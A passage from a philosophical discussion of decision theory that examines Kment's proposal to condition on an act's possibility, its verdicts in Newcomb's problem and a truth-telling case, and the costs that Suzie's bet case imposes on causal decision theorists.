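In Newcomb's problem, the advice now depends on whether the agent thinks that earlier facts and laws settle her choice. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not her choice is settled. The values are then:

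| Credence that the unaffected facts settle her choice | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.1 | about $525,800 | about $475,200 |
| 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxing becomes the better choice once an agent has more than about 0.2 per cent credence that something outside her influence settles what she does. She will therefore take both boxes only if she is almost certain that nothing does, which makes the theory much less causalist in practice than it first appears.

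That conflicts with the argument from dominance. Kment accepts dominance reasoning only when assuming that each act is possible doesn't change the probabilities of the states. He points out that without this restriction, dominance reasoning also implies that Suzie should take Bet 1.

Another objection is that the theory makes a large difference in value depend on a tiny difference in chance. Suppose the agent is certain that the unaffected facts give one of her acts a chance of 0.9999 but don't settle which act she performs. Both acts are then possible, so she takes both boxes, and she would do the same if the chance were 0.999999. If she is certain that the facts settle her act completely, the value of one-boxing jumps from $500,000 to $990,000. Kment replies that this isn't surprising, because the relevant credences jump too. Assuming that one-boxing is possible gives her no information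 about the box if both acts are possible, but a great deal if only one is. This explains the jump, but won't make it seem more reasonable to someone who doubts that she should condition on the possibility of an act.

Kment gives another case that may be harder to accept. An agent must assert or deny a theory L, and speaking truly is all that matters to her. She divides her credence as follows:

| What is the case | Credence |
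|---|---|
| L is true, and the past leads her to deny it | 0.6 |
| L is true, and the past leads her to assert it | 0.1 |
| L is false, the laws are indeterministic, and there is a 1 in 7 chance that she asserts L | 0.3 |

Her credence in L is 0.7, and conditioning on either act doesn't change it. To evaluate asserting L, she sets aside the first row, where asserting it is impossible, and L then has a probability of 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. To evaluate denying L, she sets aside the second row, and L is then false with probability 0.3/0.9, or one third. She should therefore deny L, which Kment finds plausible on reflection. But 70 per cent of the people who assert L in this situation speak truly, compared with 30 per cent of those who deny it, so under EDT she asserts it. Denying L usually fails, yet it is favoured by a theory designed to avoid Suzie's sure loss, which was supposed to count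 against CDT.

### What each answer costs

The judgment that Suzie should take Bet 2 conflicts directly with two-boxing. She should take Bet 2 only if P is more probable when she supposes taking it than when she supposes taking Bet 1, by more than 9/11. Now replace the bets with two boxes, where the opaque box contains a million dollars if and only if P is false. She takes one box by the same act that would have taken Bet 1, and both boxes by the same act that would have taken Bet 2. If supposing each act affects the probability of P as before, the million is more probable by more than 9/11 when she supposes taking one box than when she supposes taking both. That difference is worth over $800,000 to her, and taking one box costs her only $1,000, so she should take one box.

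This argument doesn't depend on Elga's assumption about impossible combinations, so a causalist can't avoid it by allowing impossible worlds. If she would take both boxes here, she has to accept that Suzie should make a bet that is sure to lose. The causalist can reply, as she did about the bookmaker's ticket, that Suzie's certainty of losing is evidence about which past Suzie has, and that Bet 1 would still have been better given that past. But Suzie's reason for preferring Bet 1 is that it would do better than Bet 2 in each possible past, and in each of those pasts the laws rule out one of the two bets, whereas in Newcomb's problem the outcomes in which the predictor is wrong are at least possible.

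A causalist who holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary can avoid that loss. She can still take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem, provided a different choice would require only microscopic differences in the past, too small to change what the predictor saw. But she takes one box when the million depends directly on P, and she loses the matching bet on the laws.
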